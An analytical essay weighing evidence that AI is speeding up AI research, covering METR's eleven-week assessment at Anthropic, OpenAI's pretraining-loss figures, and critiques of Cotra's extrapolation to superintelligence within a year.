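Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the speed-up from the amount of code written. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before. His argument is roughly that if other work were a strict bottleneck and took up half of everyone's time, faster coding could at most double the amount of useful code, so an eightfold increase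 suggests that people have found ways around the bottleneck. One reply is that they may be writing more code of less value. For instance, a team can now test many more product ideas without finding good ones much more often. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with his conclusion.

Experiments on individual programmers have been less impressive, but they are also older. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a February update, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but could say little about how much. This was because it had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and because its time records were unreliable for people running several AI agents at once.

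Companies also survey their staff. METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides much better evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the arrangements. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took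 no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of AI ability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement, which covers only well-specified tasks, is "around twice", and it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

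When METR counted models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when it began. If 80% of the extra 0.9 is due to AI, then AI alone makes progress

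1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times as fast, which is the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of less than 4%, which helps explain why they then brought their dates forward.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it lists important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

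Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less cautious. It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

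The published data allow other explanations. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit from training models to reason, a year later. This would also fit the lower figure for all developers, since the earlier period already includes OpenAI's faster growth.

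dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR's assessment rejects the idea that there was *only* a jump. The internal models matter here. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only the public ones could have argued for one step up and no change of pace, but thinks the internal ones rule that out.

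Anthropic's progress has therefore probably sped up, and by more than a single good model can explain. The claim that AI is the main cause depends much more on trusting METR. METR took no money and has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, and some of its staff had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the question closely, had predicted a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

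### What OpenAI's pretraining loss adds

Later in November, OpenAI released a different kind of measurement, the *pretraining loss* of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same sample of its own code. Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, teaches it to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

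*gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that ordinary causes could explain the break. OpenAI had failed for two years to build on larger pretraining runs, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, used the ideas it had saved up, and then scaled up quickly on computers it already had. Two years of progress at the old rate would account for less than half of the fall since February, but this doesn't refute the explanation, because the old rate is so low due to the stall.

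The graph may also exaggerate the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects its shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that the sample of unseen code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into pieces, and the comparison may not correct for that.

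Even a perfect measure of loss would miss much of what people mean by progress. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models improved enormously. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. The difference was mostly because o3 had more *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, and also points out that loss doesn't depend on this later stage.

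The reverse puzzle has appeared in 2026. OpenAI's loss breaks its trend, but two general measures of ability don't break theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use a long written answer to work through a problem. The loss data are a reason to think that pretraining at OpenAI has become much more productive, but we can't tell from them whether AI was responsible, or whether the models' abilities have accelerated nearly as much.

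### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the hidden evidence. The day after it came out, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that it naively implies superintelligence within a year. The first half of the argument estimates how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled:

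1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and computing still contributes one, software has to contribute three. If software started with two units out of three, it has to reach five, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the elasticity between them is 1, labour has to increase by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times.
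3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the increase has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. That raises the present figure to perhaps 10.

A tenfold speed-up is like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, which is worth much more than hiring nine assistants for each researcher. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good.

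It may be partly luck, because the calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. With the 1.4 that METR found for all developers, and equal contributions from software and computing, the second step gives about 3 instead of 9. The weights also matter, since tripling software progress takes about 5 times as much labour if labour accounts for 70% of research output, but 39 times as much if it accounts for only 30%. The staff's estimate is also the kind of survey answer that METR considers unreliable.

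In Tadepalli's model, with σ at 0.61, AI must be able to do at least 59% of research tasks to increase research labour tenfold, however much computing power it has. Anthropic's figure for work that AI did largely by itself was 26% in August. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since AI can help with tasks that it can't finish alone, but a tenfold speed-up needs a lot of that help.

If Cotra is right about the present, the computing-power objection weakens. In the top row of the elasticity table, extra labour could never triple software progress. So either experiments are a less strict bottleneck than that row assumes, or AI isn't the main reason for the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this.

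The second half of the argument is that the speed-up will compound, and here Cotra needs much more than METR's finding. Suppose AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November, as in one of the histories that Lifland and colleagues consider. The extra speed due to AI then grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. It could continue in several ways:

| What happens to the extra speed | Pace in November 2027 | Progress in the year to then, in years at the old rate |
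|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Rises by 0.5 every six months | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Grows 3.5 times every six months | 9.6 | 4.1 |

Only the last row looks like an explosion, and it requires r, after accounting for limited experiments, to be high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of each improvement. A company that has doubled its pace once hasn't shown that r is this high. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning models, the pace could stay where it is.

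Even in the last row, AI makes only about four years' worth of progress at the old rate by November 2027. Cotra's conclusion therefore holds only if superintelligence is about four years away at the old rate, or if the loop compounds faster than that row assumes. METR's measurements also come from well-specified tasks, so the argument depends on progress on such tasks carrying over to work in which nobody can easily check the answer.

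The extrapolation can at least be tested soon. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay, which implies an old rate of about 15. By November 2027, it would gain about 26 points on the steady path in the table and about 63 on the compounding path. After six months the two paths would be only about 5 points apart, well within the margin of error for a single model on Epoch AI's similar index. But a gain of less than 30 points by November 2027 would be strong evidence against compounding, especially if Claude were doing most of the company's research by then. Outsiders could run this test only if Anthropic published its internal models' scores, and a deliberate slowdown would spoil it.
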